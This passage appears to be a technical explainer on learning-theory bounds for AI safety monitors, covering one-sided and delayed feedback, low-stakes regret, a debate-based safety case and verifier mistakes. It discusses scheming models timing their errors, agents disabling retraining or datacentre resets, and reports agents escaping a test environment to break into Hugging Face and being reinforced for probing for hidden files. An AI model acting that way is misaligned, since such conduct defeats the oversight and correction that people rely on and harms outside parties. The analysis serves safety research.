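- If it doesn't need to miss any, the number of mistakes stays below a constant. The learner flags every item that at least one surviving rule flags. All its mistakes are false alarms, so it gets a label for each one.
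- If it has to miss some violations but a finite number is enough, the number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt T$.
- If no finite number is enough, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$. This happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for a cut-off on a continuous score.

The effective width is the smallest sufficient number of misses, plus one. With full feedback, the number of mistakes is either constant or proportional to $T$, and the Littlestone dimension alone determines which. With one-sided feedback, two classes of the same dimension can lead to very different numbers of mistakes. For example, consider two classes of Littlestone dimension 1 over infinitely many accounts. If exactly one account is unsafe, the number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt T$. If exactly one is safe, the learner flags everything until a reviewer finds the safe account, and makes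 one mistake.

Every finite class has a constant bound, but the constant can be too large to be useful. On the severity score, a learner that flags everything possibly unsafe can raise 1,023 false alarms, one for each score, if the scores arrive in ascending order. The learner with random flags has a bound of $62 + 2\sqrt T$, which is lower than 1,023 for runs of up to about 230,000 rounds.

Random flags stop working if an attacker can predict them. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that a learner doesn't need random flags. For any class of finite Littlestone dimension $L$, some deterministic learner makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes, compared with $\sqrt{LT}$ for a randomized learner. For some classes, no deterministic learner can improve on the order of $\sqrt{LT\log T}$.

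In the intruder example, a deterministic learner can count the items it has passed from each unlabelled account and flag the next item once the count reaches 100. It makes at most about 200 mistakes over 10,000 rounds, almost the same as the learner that flags at random. But an attacker who knows this method can rely on getting 100 violations through, whereas random flagging gives each violation a 1% chance of detection. For general classes, Chase and Mehalel keep a similar count for every rule, recording how often that rule would have flagged an item that the learner passed.

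Random flags help more when no rule in the class fits all the labels. Suppose the best rule disagrees with $k$ labels over $T$ rounds, and the learner's mistakes would grow like $\sqrt T$ if that rule fit them all. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the best bound on mistakes is $k + \sqrt T$ with random flags and $\sqrt{kT}$ without them. For $k = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, these bounds are 200 and 1,000.

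A monitor that works through a stored log could choose which action to judge next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study this case in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* and find four possible growth rates instead of three. As the number of items $n$ increases, the expected number of mistakes can stay constant, grow no faster than $\log n$, grow roughly like $\sqrt n$, or grow in proportion to $n$.

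### Labels that arrive late

Even if reviewers label every item, the learner may have to judge $D$ more items before each label arrives. Developers can handle the delay by running $D+1$ copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its label before its next turn. Each copy makes at most $M$ mistakes, so together they make at most $(D+1)M$. With a delay of 99 items, the bound for the severity score is 1,000 mistakes, the same as when reviewers label 1% of items without delay. Some of the harm may be permanent by the time a correction arrives.

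A better deterministic learner can at most halve this number. The adversary can present each item in the mistake tree 100 times in a row, so that the first label arrives only after the last copy. It can then always choose a label that contradicts at least 50 of the learner's 100 predictions, so ten items produce at least 500 mistakes.

Delay does much less damage when items arrive at random. Over 10,000 random items, a learner with a continuous cut-off averages at most 9.8 mistakes without delay and at most 109 with a delay of 99 items, because in the worst case it gets the first 99 items wrong and then learns as before. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found more generally that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the data, but only adds to it when the data are random.

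Late feedback may also not show which prediction was wrong. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2024) considers a learner that answers $r$ items and then finds out only whether all its answers were right. Its algorithm takes a weighted vote among copies of an ordinary learner. The copies that voted with the majority on all $r$ items may hold as little as $1/2^r$ of the total weight, so a report of an error may discredit only that small share. As a result, the mistake bound grows exponentially with $r$.

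### Final verdicts and full reasoning

A monitor that writes out its reasoning faces a similar difficulty if reviewers correct only its verdict. For next-token rules of Littlestone dimension $d$ that run for $\ell$ steps, the mistake bound is of order $d\log(d\ell)$, compared with $d$ if reviewers supply the full correct reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* independently proves the bound of $d$.

The logarithm comes from counting paths. Suppose an adversary who reveals only verdicts can force $m$ mistakes, using a mistake tree of depth $m$. Doron-Arad and colleagues replace each item in this tree with a smaller tree that shows every way of writing $\ell$ tokens. The expanded tree has depth $m\ell$, and at least $2^m$ of its paths fit some next-token rule. But a class of dimension $d$ can fit at most $(m\ell)^{2d}$ paths in a tree of that depth, so

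$$2^m \le (m\ell)^{2d}.$$

For $d = 10$, this allows at most 369 mistakes in a thousand steps and 582 in a million. A learner that sees all the correct steps makes at most ten mistakes in either case.

When the learner sees only verdicts, the bound doesn't depend on the chain length $\ell$ for some classes, but it grows with $\log\ell$ for others, where small disagreements between the rules accumulate. Suppose that at every step a different random fraction $1/\ell$ of the rules outputs an unusual token. A learner that sees each step can predict the usual token, and every mistake eliminates almost all the rules. Over the whole chain, however, about 63% of the rules output an unusual token at some point. If this changes their verdict, a mistake about the verdict leaves more than a third of the rules still possible, so the learner needs many more corrections. Doron-Arad and colleagues also construct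 classes for essentially every growth rate between constant and logarithmic.

For randomly drawn examples, the difference can be larger. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the next-token rules have finite VC dimension, the number of fully worked examples a learner needs doesn't depend on the examples' length. If the learner sees only verdicts, the number can grow in proportion to the length for some classes.

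Full reasoning can also reduce the computation needed for learning, even when it doesn't improve the best mistake bound. This happens with linear next-token rules that read the last $n$ bits. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of learning certain circuits, no efficient algorithm that receives only verdicts can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number. With full reasoning, an efficient algorithm makes at most on the order of $n^2\log n$ mistakes.

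The bound of $d$ mistakes doesn't extend to a regret bound when no rule fits all the reasoning. The learner that achieves it counts any wrong token as a mistake, so it looks for the rule that best fits the reasoning. Another rule might fit the reasoning less well but give better verdicts.

These bounds also assume that the correct rule always writes the same token in the same context, whereas language models usually choose tokens at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues give an example with two possible rules, one that flips the previous bit with probability 1/4 and one that flips it with probability 3/4. A learner that sees every bit can soon tell which rule is in use. After nine steps from a fixed start, though, the last bit is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{1024}$ under one rule and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{1024}$ under the other. A learner that sees only this bit needs on the order of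 hundreds of thousands of verdicts to tell the rules apart. Each wrong guess about the rule adds little regret, because even a learner that knew the rule would get almost half the verdicts wrong. But when the number of steps $\ell$ is odd, the total expected regret can grow at least in proportion to $2^\ell$.

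## Is a bounded number of mistakes enough for safety?

Suppose reviewers label each item immediately, so the monitor for the severity score makes at most ten mistakes. All ten could be trivial, or one of them could ruin the company. The mistake bound is ten in both cases because it limits only the number of mistakes, not the harm they do.

### Two runs with ten mistakes

A company's monitor uses the halving algorithm and flags on ties. Nine actions arrive, with scores of 512, 768, 896, 960, 992, 1,008, 1,016, 1,020 and 1,022. The monitor flags them all, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each before labelling it safe. The two remaining rules are a cut-off at 1,023 and the rule that flags nothing. The next action scores 1,023, so the two rules disagree and the monitor flags it.

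In one case, the monitor flags this action too, and the reviewer finds it also safe. The ten mistakes have taken 100 minutes.

In the other version, the staff are tired of false alarms and have just set the monitor to pass an action when there is a tie. The action is an agent's command to delete the company's customer records and every backup. The monitor passes it, and the records are gone. This is the monitor's tenth and last mistake, because only one rule now fits the labels.

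If each mistake costs at most $\rho$, then $M$ mistakes cost at most $M\rho$. Ten mistakes cost at most $500 if the worst one costs $50, and at most $100 million if the worst one costs $10 million. A mistake bound is therefore reassuring only if the company could afford its worst mistake several times.

For the severity score, developers could use up the mistakes in testing, before anything is at stake, since ten mistakes leave a single rule. For a larger class of rules, they would need to know the exact bound and have testers who could find every remaining mistake. If a monitor with a bound of 1,000 has made 400 mistakes in testing, it could make up to 600 more at any time after release, even all in a row. Christiano warns in the Arbital post on adversarial errors that such systems "may fail at inopportune times".

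### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, Christiano proposed that alignment researchers first study situations in which no small number of decisions matters much. Developers then care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use his definition, which has two main quantities:

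- $\rho$ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the outcome.
- $k$ is the delay before retraining takes effect. The developers can train the system on everything up to decision $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$.

The target is that, over $T$ decisions, the outcome is worse than an aligned model would have achieved by at most

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}\big).$$

Suppose an agent's worst possible decision costs $100 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Leaving out constant factors, the target allows these losses:

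| Decisions | Total loss allowed | Average per decision | Loss if every decision is the worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 million | $100 | $1 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 | $100 million |
| 100 million | $100 million | $1 | $10 billion |

The average falls as the system keeps running, but for the first $k^2$ decisions (10,000 here), the target allows the worst possible loss on every decision. The system can do up to $\rho k$ of damage, or $10,000, before retraining can have any effect. The setting counts as low-stakes only if this amount is small compared with everything the system could put at risk. If the worst decision costs $10 million instead, $\rho k$ is a billion dollars.

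The delay may cost less than this formula suggests. Joulani and colleagues prove a regret bound for the same rotation of copies that limits mistakes when labels arrive late. If a learner without delay loses at most $\rho\sqrt{T}$, then each of $k$ copies makes $T/k$ decisions, and together they lose at most

$$k\cdot\rho\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

For a million decisions, that is $1 million instead of $10 million. However, the theorem assumes that the length of the delay doesn't depend on the learner's decisions. An agent that hides its worst actions breaks this assumption, because feedback on those actions takes longest to arrive.

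### Why changing inputs become affordable

Developers who freeze a model before release have to anticipate every kind of decision it will face. In the low-stakes setting, they can instead keep training it on the decisions it actually faces. When the inputs change, the model may make bad decisions until it adapts through retraining, but those decisions do little harm.

Christiano turns this into a bound by asking what each decision would cost if everything after it went well. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Write $y_t$ for the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned model's. Once the system has given $y_t$, handing over to the aligned model means that the next output is $y_{t+1}^*$, so

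$$U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*).$$

If we add up the losses from single decisions, all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is the value of aligned decisions throughout minus the value the system achieved. This difference is a form of regret, with the aligned model replacing the best rule in the class. The left-hand side is a sum of $T$ losses, none larger than $\rho$.

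If developers can measure these losses and train on them, online gradient descent keeps its regret against a fixed aligned model to order $\rho\sqrt{T}$, provided the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters and there is no extra delay ($k=1$). Christiano expects longer delays to make little difference to the argument. The argument does not require future inputs to resemble past ones, so the same bound covers the extra loss while the model adapts to new inputs.

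The developers still need a training signal that measures the losses correctly. They can't compute $U_t$ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore accepts the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time. This doesn't solve the problem of human judges who are systematically wrong.

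### Neural networks and the missing proof

The bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ holds for convex losses because gradient descent then has the parameters that best fit its past data at every step, subject to a penalty on extreme values. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, and Christiano concedes that researchers can usually prove little of interest about gradient descent on such networks.

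He expects a similar bound to hold anyway. When gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so he thinks the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method must already include an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this explanation provides most of the support required for the regret argument. The experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly fitted the theory, and he said he would revise his view if new ones didn't.

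Regret bounds are also hard to apply here because they usually compare a learner with one fixed rule, while the aligned model in Christiano's argument becomes more capable as the system does. He suggests instead comparing the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder.

Regret compares a system with the best model that training can find, so a bound on regret doesn't limit the harm itself. If training can't produce a model that recognises a certain kind of fraud, a system could have zero regret and still miss every case of it.

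A similar bound also can't hold for every network and every sequence of inputs. Suppose a network can represent any cut-off on a continuous score. The adversary that keeps halving the range where the cut-off could lie can label each item by tossing a coin, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. Christiano's expectation must therefore depend on the inputs that arise in practice, or on a loss less strict than a count of mistakes.

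### A safety case based on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The developers in the sketch train the agent through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that simulates human judgement decides the outcome, and training rewards the copies accordingly. The game is meant to make honest answers the best strategy for both copies.

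After this training, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and might do what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Any of the agent's actions can be debated, and the developers retrain the agent on the debate results every $k$ steps. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true each time.

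The developers have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither side could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher ceiling, $\varepsilon$.
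4. At an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about drift applies Christiano's argument. The final claim also depends on that argument because it assumes the ceiling on errors, and it requires a deployment that can tolerate errors at that rate. Both claims fail when a few errors can do great harm. The claims about the debate game mostly concern what happens before deployment, but the reward signal for online training depends on them.

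To support the final claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect. They use $Z$ for the number of bad actions that sabotage would take, and leave its value open. Suppose $Z$ is 20 and the agent takes 5,000 actions in a run, with an error rate at the ceiling of 0.1%. It then makes five errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about one in three million.

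The paper also gives a version of Christiano's formula that allows for errors in the debate itself:

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Retraining can't remove the errors in this term, because even a system that has learned to play the game well still makes them. If the worst decision costs $100 and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1%, the average loss allowed per decision never falls below ten cents, however long the system runs.

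Buhl and colleagues write that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they identify several gaps:

- Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model explores all the strategies that would earn it a high reward. A model might avoid some of them deliberately, so that training doesn't reinforce them.
- A debater may be able to win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with realistic computing power. The authors were optimistic that a new debate protocol would prevent this, but they treated it as an open question.
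- That protocol works only if small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. They had no evidence to offer for this.
- The simulated judges need to be right often enough, and their errors must not follow a pattern that a debater could exploit.

It is also unclear what should count as one action when the agent learns online in the datacentre. The answer affects $k$, the error rate and the number of actions that sabotage requires.

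### Errors that a model chooses

The figure of one in three million assumes that errors occur at random. UK AISI points out in its 2025 research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures this way, but that the worst case for safety is a model that controls when it fails. Suppose the research agent makes 20 errors in one run out of every four, and none in the other three. Its error rate is still 0.1%, but it makes enough errors for sabotage in a quarter of its runs.

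A bound on long-run average loss allows this pattern, so the safety case depends on the ceiling holding within each run. Retraining during the run may help, but only with errors that the debates detect, and a scheming model would be more likely to make errors that they miss. Buhl and colleagues hope that people are less likely to misjudge the most severe errors, so that the remaining errors are minor. They call this plausible but have no evidence for it.

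Christiano considers models of this kind in the Arbital post. A search for models that do well in training might select one that does well only to survive the search, and that model might behave quite differently once the stakes are high enough or the selection pressure is gone. He argues that it can't do this often, because each time it misbehaves and is corrected, it loses weight relative to any honest model still being considered. For example, if the dishonest models start with 1,000 times the weight of the honest one and each correction halves their weight, the honest model is ahead after ten corrections.

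This reply holds only if the candidates include an honest model and the selection process continues after release. Christiano adds that the process could still fail, for instance by getting stuck in a local optimum. Even if it works, it only limits the number of misdeeds. He sees no good way to control when a learner fails, so he concludes that developers should build systems that can survive a few failures at the worst possible moments.

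An error may also disable the correction process. Christiano rules this out by assuming that AI systems cannot corrupt their training quickly or take control of resources from people. If one did, $k$ would in effect become infinite, and the bound would no longer apply. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might switch off its online training or interfere with the reset of the datacentre. They rely on security to prevent this, and suggest regular outside checks that the company is following the protocol. These measures are reasonable, but the evidence for them has to come from security testing, because a mistake bound cannot show whether an agent can break out.

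Small errors raise a different problem because their effects can combine. Suppose 20 bad actions complete an act of sabotage, but an aligned model could still repair the damage after 19. Christiano's accounting then assigns almost no loss to the first 19 actions and the full loss from the sabotage to the twentieth. Requiring many bad actions therefore doesn't by itself make $\rho$, the largest loss from one decision, small. The developers also have to keep the system from getting close to the last step.

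Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues think the agent could get around this by making statements that are misleading but not strictly false, or that different runs could coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

Christiano describes a world in which safeguards slow every large change, yet AI systems could still do enormous damage through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. His bound covers the sum of these small losses, but only if the training signal registers each one.

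### The delay before OpenAI stopped its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
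| 26 May | Agents gain unauthorised internet access; an internal team notices such access around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual agent activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
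| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source and begins to contain them |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents nine days after it began. An agent that takes one action a minute takes 12,960 actions in that time. Since $k$ is measured in decisions rather than days, the same human delay means a larger $k$ when agents are faster or more numerous.

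The delay was 55 days, measured from 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of these should have led to an earlier response. Its account of the delay has had limited outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the earlier warnings and most of the response.

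The incident shows that a developer can misjudge both $\rho$ and $k$, though it doesn't test a regret bound, since nobody was retraining the agents on corrections during these tests. OpenAI believed that the test environment would contain its agents. The safety case makes a similar assumption about its datacentre, although the datacentre in the sketch would have no outside connection. The agents' actions reached another company, and OpenAI didn't know that it had something to correct until a week after the break-in.

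Faster retraining alone might not have helped, because more frequent updates would teach a model to cheat sooner if the reward favours cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main model, in which agents increasingly cheated by probing their environment for hidden files and weaknesses, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

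OpenAI has since shortened the delay for the cases it can detect. After one of the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. For an agent that takes one action a minute, that allows 30 further actions instead of 12,960. The 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises the alarm, and OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

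## Can missed violations be avoided by raising more alarms or asking for help?

When an intruder controls exactly one of 1,023 accounts, a monitor that passes everything until its first mistake makes only one mistake, a missed violation. If the company can't tolerate even one missed violation, the monitor has to flag every account that could still be the intruder's. An adversary can then present 1,022 innocent accounts first, and the monitor raises 1,022 false alarms. *Verify to Amplify* proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes in either case.

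### What one permitted miss is worth

On the severity score, a monitor that flags everything that could be unsafe never misses a violation but can raise 1,023 false alarms. If it is allowed one miss, it makes at most 44 mistakes in total.

To achieve this, the monitor passes an item only if at most 44 of the remaining cut-offs would flag it, and it lowers this limit by one after each false alarm. The first false alarm then removes at least 45 cut-offs, the next at least 44, and so on, so there can be at most 40 false alarms before the first miss. If the monitor misses a violation after $j$ false alarms, at most $44-j$ cut-offs remain. It then flags anything that could be unsafe, which adds at most $43-j$ false alarms, for a total of at most 44 mistakes including the miss.

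For any class of $N$ rules and a budget of $k$ missed violations, *Verify to Amplify* bounds the total number of mistakes by the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i} \le N.$$

For cut-offs, an adversary can always force this many, because it can split the remaining cut-offs at any point. The table gives the results for 1,024 cut-offs. Its last three columns give the worst possible total, in false alarms, when each missed violation counts as 10, 100 or 1,000 false alarms.

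| Misses allowed | Total mistakes | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 | 53 | 143 | 1,043 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 216 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 12 | 39 | 309 | 3,009 |
| 4 | 11 | 47 | 407 | 4,007 |
| 5 | 10 | 55 | 505 | 5,005 |

The company should allow one miss at a cost ratio of 100 and none at 1,000, though the margin at 1,000 is small. The paper also defines a weighted dimension that gives the exact lowest worst-case cost. At a ratio of 100, that cost is 141 rather than 143, because the monitor doesn't have to fix its budget in advance.

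### A mistake tree with a budget

The paper is about verifiers that read a chain of reasoning and report the first faulty step. A verifier makes a soundness mistake if it reports the fault too late or not at all, and so accepts a wrong step. It makes a completeness mistake if it reports a fault too early, and so rejects a correct step. If the steps are an agent's planned actions and "wrong" means unsafe, a soundness mistake is a missed violation and a completeness mistake is a false alarm.

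A verifier can check a whole chain by judging one step at a time and stopping at the first one it rejects. This produces no more mistakes of either kind than judging single steps, each preceded only by correct steps. Judging single steps also produces no more mistakes of either kind than checking whole chains, if there is some step that every candidate verifier rejects. Theorems about single steps therefore apply to whole chains.

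An adversary against a learner with a budget of $k$ missed violations still follows a mistake tree, but the tree no longer has to be complete. Since the adversary always contradicts the prediction, each "unsafe" label on a path is a missed violation and each "safe" label is a false alarm. A tree is $(k,m)$-difficult if every path with at most $k$ "unsafe" labels has length at least $m$. Paths with more "unsafe" labels can be shorter, because a learner that stays within its budget never reaches the end of one. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension (SC-Littlestone dimension) is the largest $m$ for which the class shatters a $(k,m)$-difficult tree.

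Take a severity score with six levels, which has seven possible cut-offs, counting the rule that flags nothing. The Littlestone dimension is 2. With a budget of one missed violation, however, the adversary can force three mistakes with the following tree, which starts from an item that scores 3:

| Scores and labels along the path | Missed violations | Length | Cut-off that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
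| 3 unsafe, 1 unsafe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 unsafe, 1 safe, 2 unsafe | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 unsafe, 1 safe, 2 safe | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 safe, 5 unsafe, 4 unsafe | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 safe, 5 unsafe, 4 safe | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 safe, 5 safe, 6 unsafe | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 safe, 5 safe, 6 safe | 0 | 3 | flags nothing |

The only path of length 2 contains two missed violations, so a learner that is allowed to miss two can follow it and make only two mistakes. If the learner is allowed only one miss, it has to flag the item that scores 1 after missing the item that scores 3, and the adversary can then force a third mistake.

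*Verify to Amplify* proves that the SC-Littlestone dimension is the smallest bound on total mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee with a budget of $k$ soundness mistakes. The optimal learner adapts Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each item, it computes the dimension of the rules that pass the item with budget $k$, which is what a false alarm would leave, and of the rules that flag it with budget $k-1$, which is what a missed violation would leave. It then makes the prediction that would leave the smaller dimension if wrong. With no budget left, it flags every item that any surviving rule flags.

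How much a miss is worth depends heavily on the class:

- Suppose each of 50 tools is either permitted or forbidden, in any combination. A monitor that flags each tool until a reviewer approves it makes at most 50 mistakes, all of them false alarms. The Littlestone dimension is also 50, so avoiding every miss costs nothing extra.
- Suppose exactly 30 of 100 tools are forbidden, and an intruder also controls one of 10,000 accounts. The total is 10,069 mistakes with no misses allowed and 71 with one. Raising the budget to 30 doesn't improve on 71, but a budget of 31 reduces the total to 31.
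- In one geometric class, the unknown rule depends on a direction in 11-dimensional space. The Littlestone dimension is 10. A learner that may miss up to nine violations can still be forced to raise false alarms forever, because a false alarm may rule out only a thin slice of the possible directions.

A company that knows only the Littlestone dimension therefore can't tell how many extra alarms or requests for help it would need to avoid every miss. The paper acknowledges that the optimal learner may also take too long to run for large classes.

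### What a verifier adds to reasoning

Besides blocking bad steps, a verifier can help a model complete a long chain of correct ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever all its earlier steps are correct. Its chance of writing 20 correct steps in a row is about one in a million. With a perfect verifier, the model can retry each step until the verifier accepts it. Sixteen attempts per step are enough to complete the chain with 99% probability.

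*Verify to Amplify* extends this to a verifier that has to learn from its mistakes. During training, an expert checks the steps that the model and the verifier produce together. The developers then choose one version of the verifier, freeze it, and use it on new problems from the same source. The combined system either gives a full chain of reasoning or answers "I don't know".

Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the verifier's bounds on soundness and completeness mistakes. For a target error rate $\varepsilon$, the theorem limits the share of new problems with a wrong chain to

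$$\varepsilon_s = \varepsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c},$$

with high probability over the training. If the verifier makes at most one soundness mistake and 43 completeness mistakes, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, then at most about 0.02% of problems get a wrong chain. With $M_s = 0$, none do. Completeness mistakes mainly lead to more "I don't know" answers.

The theorem lets the developers combine several models, as long as at least one has a reasonable chance of finding each next step. On problems where none does, the system may never find an answer. The verifier also checks only whether each step is correct, so a chain of harmless steps that gets nowhere would pass unless the expert's labels also require progress.

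False alarms can cause missed violations later. The paper constructs a model that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes one particular bad step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so records of the model working with one don't include this behavior. A verifier trained only on those records sometimes rejects a correct step, and its training hasn't covered the bad step that often follows.

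In this construction, a verifier trained on $m$ such records has either a constant rate of completeness errors or a soundness error rate of at least order $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Training on the verifier's own interactions lowers the soundness error rate to order $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent may likewise try another approach when a monitor blocks it, so developers need corrections on what the agent does after a false alarm.

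### A third answer

An unsure monitor could decline to give a verdict. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a "knows what it knows" model, in which a learner may predict only when it is certain and must otherwise output "I don't know". When some rule fits all the labels, the learner is certain exactly when all the rules that fit the labels seen so far agree.

Abstaining removes wrong predictions, but it doesn't reduce the work when an adversary chooses the items. If the adversary presents safe items in ascending order of severity score, each one leaves a new cut-off in dispute, so the learner abstains 1,023 times. Goel and colleagues note that in this model the learner can abstain as many times as there are possible items.

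The problem is much easier when items are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In online selective classification, which studies this case, the learner again predicts only when the surviving rules agree, and it aims to abstain rarely. If the rule is a cut-off on a continuous score, the learner abstains only on scores between the highest labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe. The newest of $t$ random items falls in that gap only if it is the highest-scoring safe item or the lowest-scoring unsafe one, which happens with probability at most $2/t$. Over 10,000 items, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 20 times on average and makes no wrong predictions.

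An adversary can't spoil this result by inserting items among the random ones. Each inserted item receives a correct label, so it can only narrow the gap. The learner may abstain on many of the inserted items, but it doesn't abstain more often on the random ones.

Requiring certainty works badly for other classes. Suppose only a narrow band of scores is unsafe, and all items so far have been safe. Any new score might lie in the band, so a learner that requires certainty abstains on every new item, however many there are. A learner that instead passes an item between two safe ones may miss one violation, but that mistake shows where the band is, and the learner can then treat the band's two edges as cut-offs.

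Goel and colleagues turn this into a general method for random items mixed with adversarial ones. In each round, an adversary either lets a random item through or replaces it with any item it likes. The learner doesn't know which has happened. It predicts or abstains, and one fixed rule in the class determines the label. The total error is

$$\text{wrong predictions on all items} \;+\; \text{abstentions on random items}.$$

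An abstention doesn't count as an error if an adversary chose the item, but a wrong prediction always counts. The bound on the total error stays the same even if the adversary replaces nearly every item.

The learner needs to know the distribution of the random items. It uses this to calculate the chance that $k$ randomly drawn items could still have any combination of labels under the surviving rules. It starts with $k$ equal to the VC dimension $d$ and treats each new item as follows:

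1. It calculates what this chance would become if the item were safe, and what it would become if the item were unsafe.
2. If both labels would leave at least 60% of the current chance, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the larger chance. If the prediction is wrong, the chance falls by more than 40%.
4. When the chance drops to $T^{-k}$ or less, where $T$ is the number of rounds, it reduces $k$ by one.

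When $k$ reaches 1, the learner predicts only if all the surviving rules agree.

Each wrong prediction cuts the chance so sharply that the learner can make only about $2k\ln T$ of them before $k$ falls. The learner also rarely abstains on random items. If both labels left the chance high, then $k+1$ random items could probably have any combination of labels, but the learner reduces $k$ only after that has become very unlikely. For a class of VC dimension 3 and 10,000 rounds, the expected totals are at most about 92 wrong predictions and 18 abstentions on random items.

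Goel and colleagues have results for only some classes when the learner doesn't know the distribution. For VC dimension 1, the total error is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is roughly 300 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

If the distribution is known, the guarantee holds even if nobody labels the items on which the learner abstains, so a company could block those items without reviewing them. It would still need labels for the items that the monitor passes, and one-sided feedback does not provide those labels.

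The theorem penalizes abstentions lightly, but an attacker can force the monitor to abstain any number of times, and each abstention takes up reviewers' time or blocks the company's work. Some of the 92 wrong predictions may also be missed violations, so the method doesn't protect a company that can't tolerate even one missed violation.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that is unsure can ask a person what to do before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with access to a mentor who always follows the same policy. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, it sees and takes the action that the mentor's policy would choose, which may not be the best one. The agent receives no other feedback.

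Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding one throughout is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

An agent that is safe with probability 99.99% in each of 10,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely, so a low average risk is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the chances of being safe in each round, and define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want this regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it eventually needs little help.

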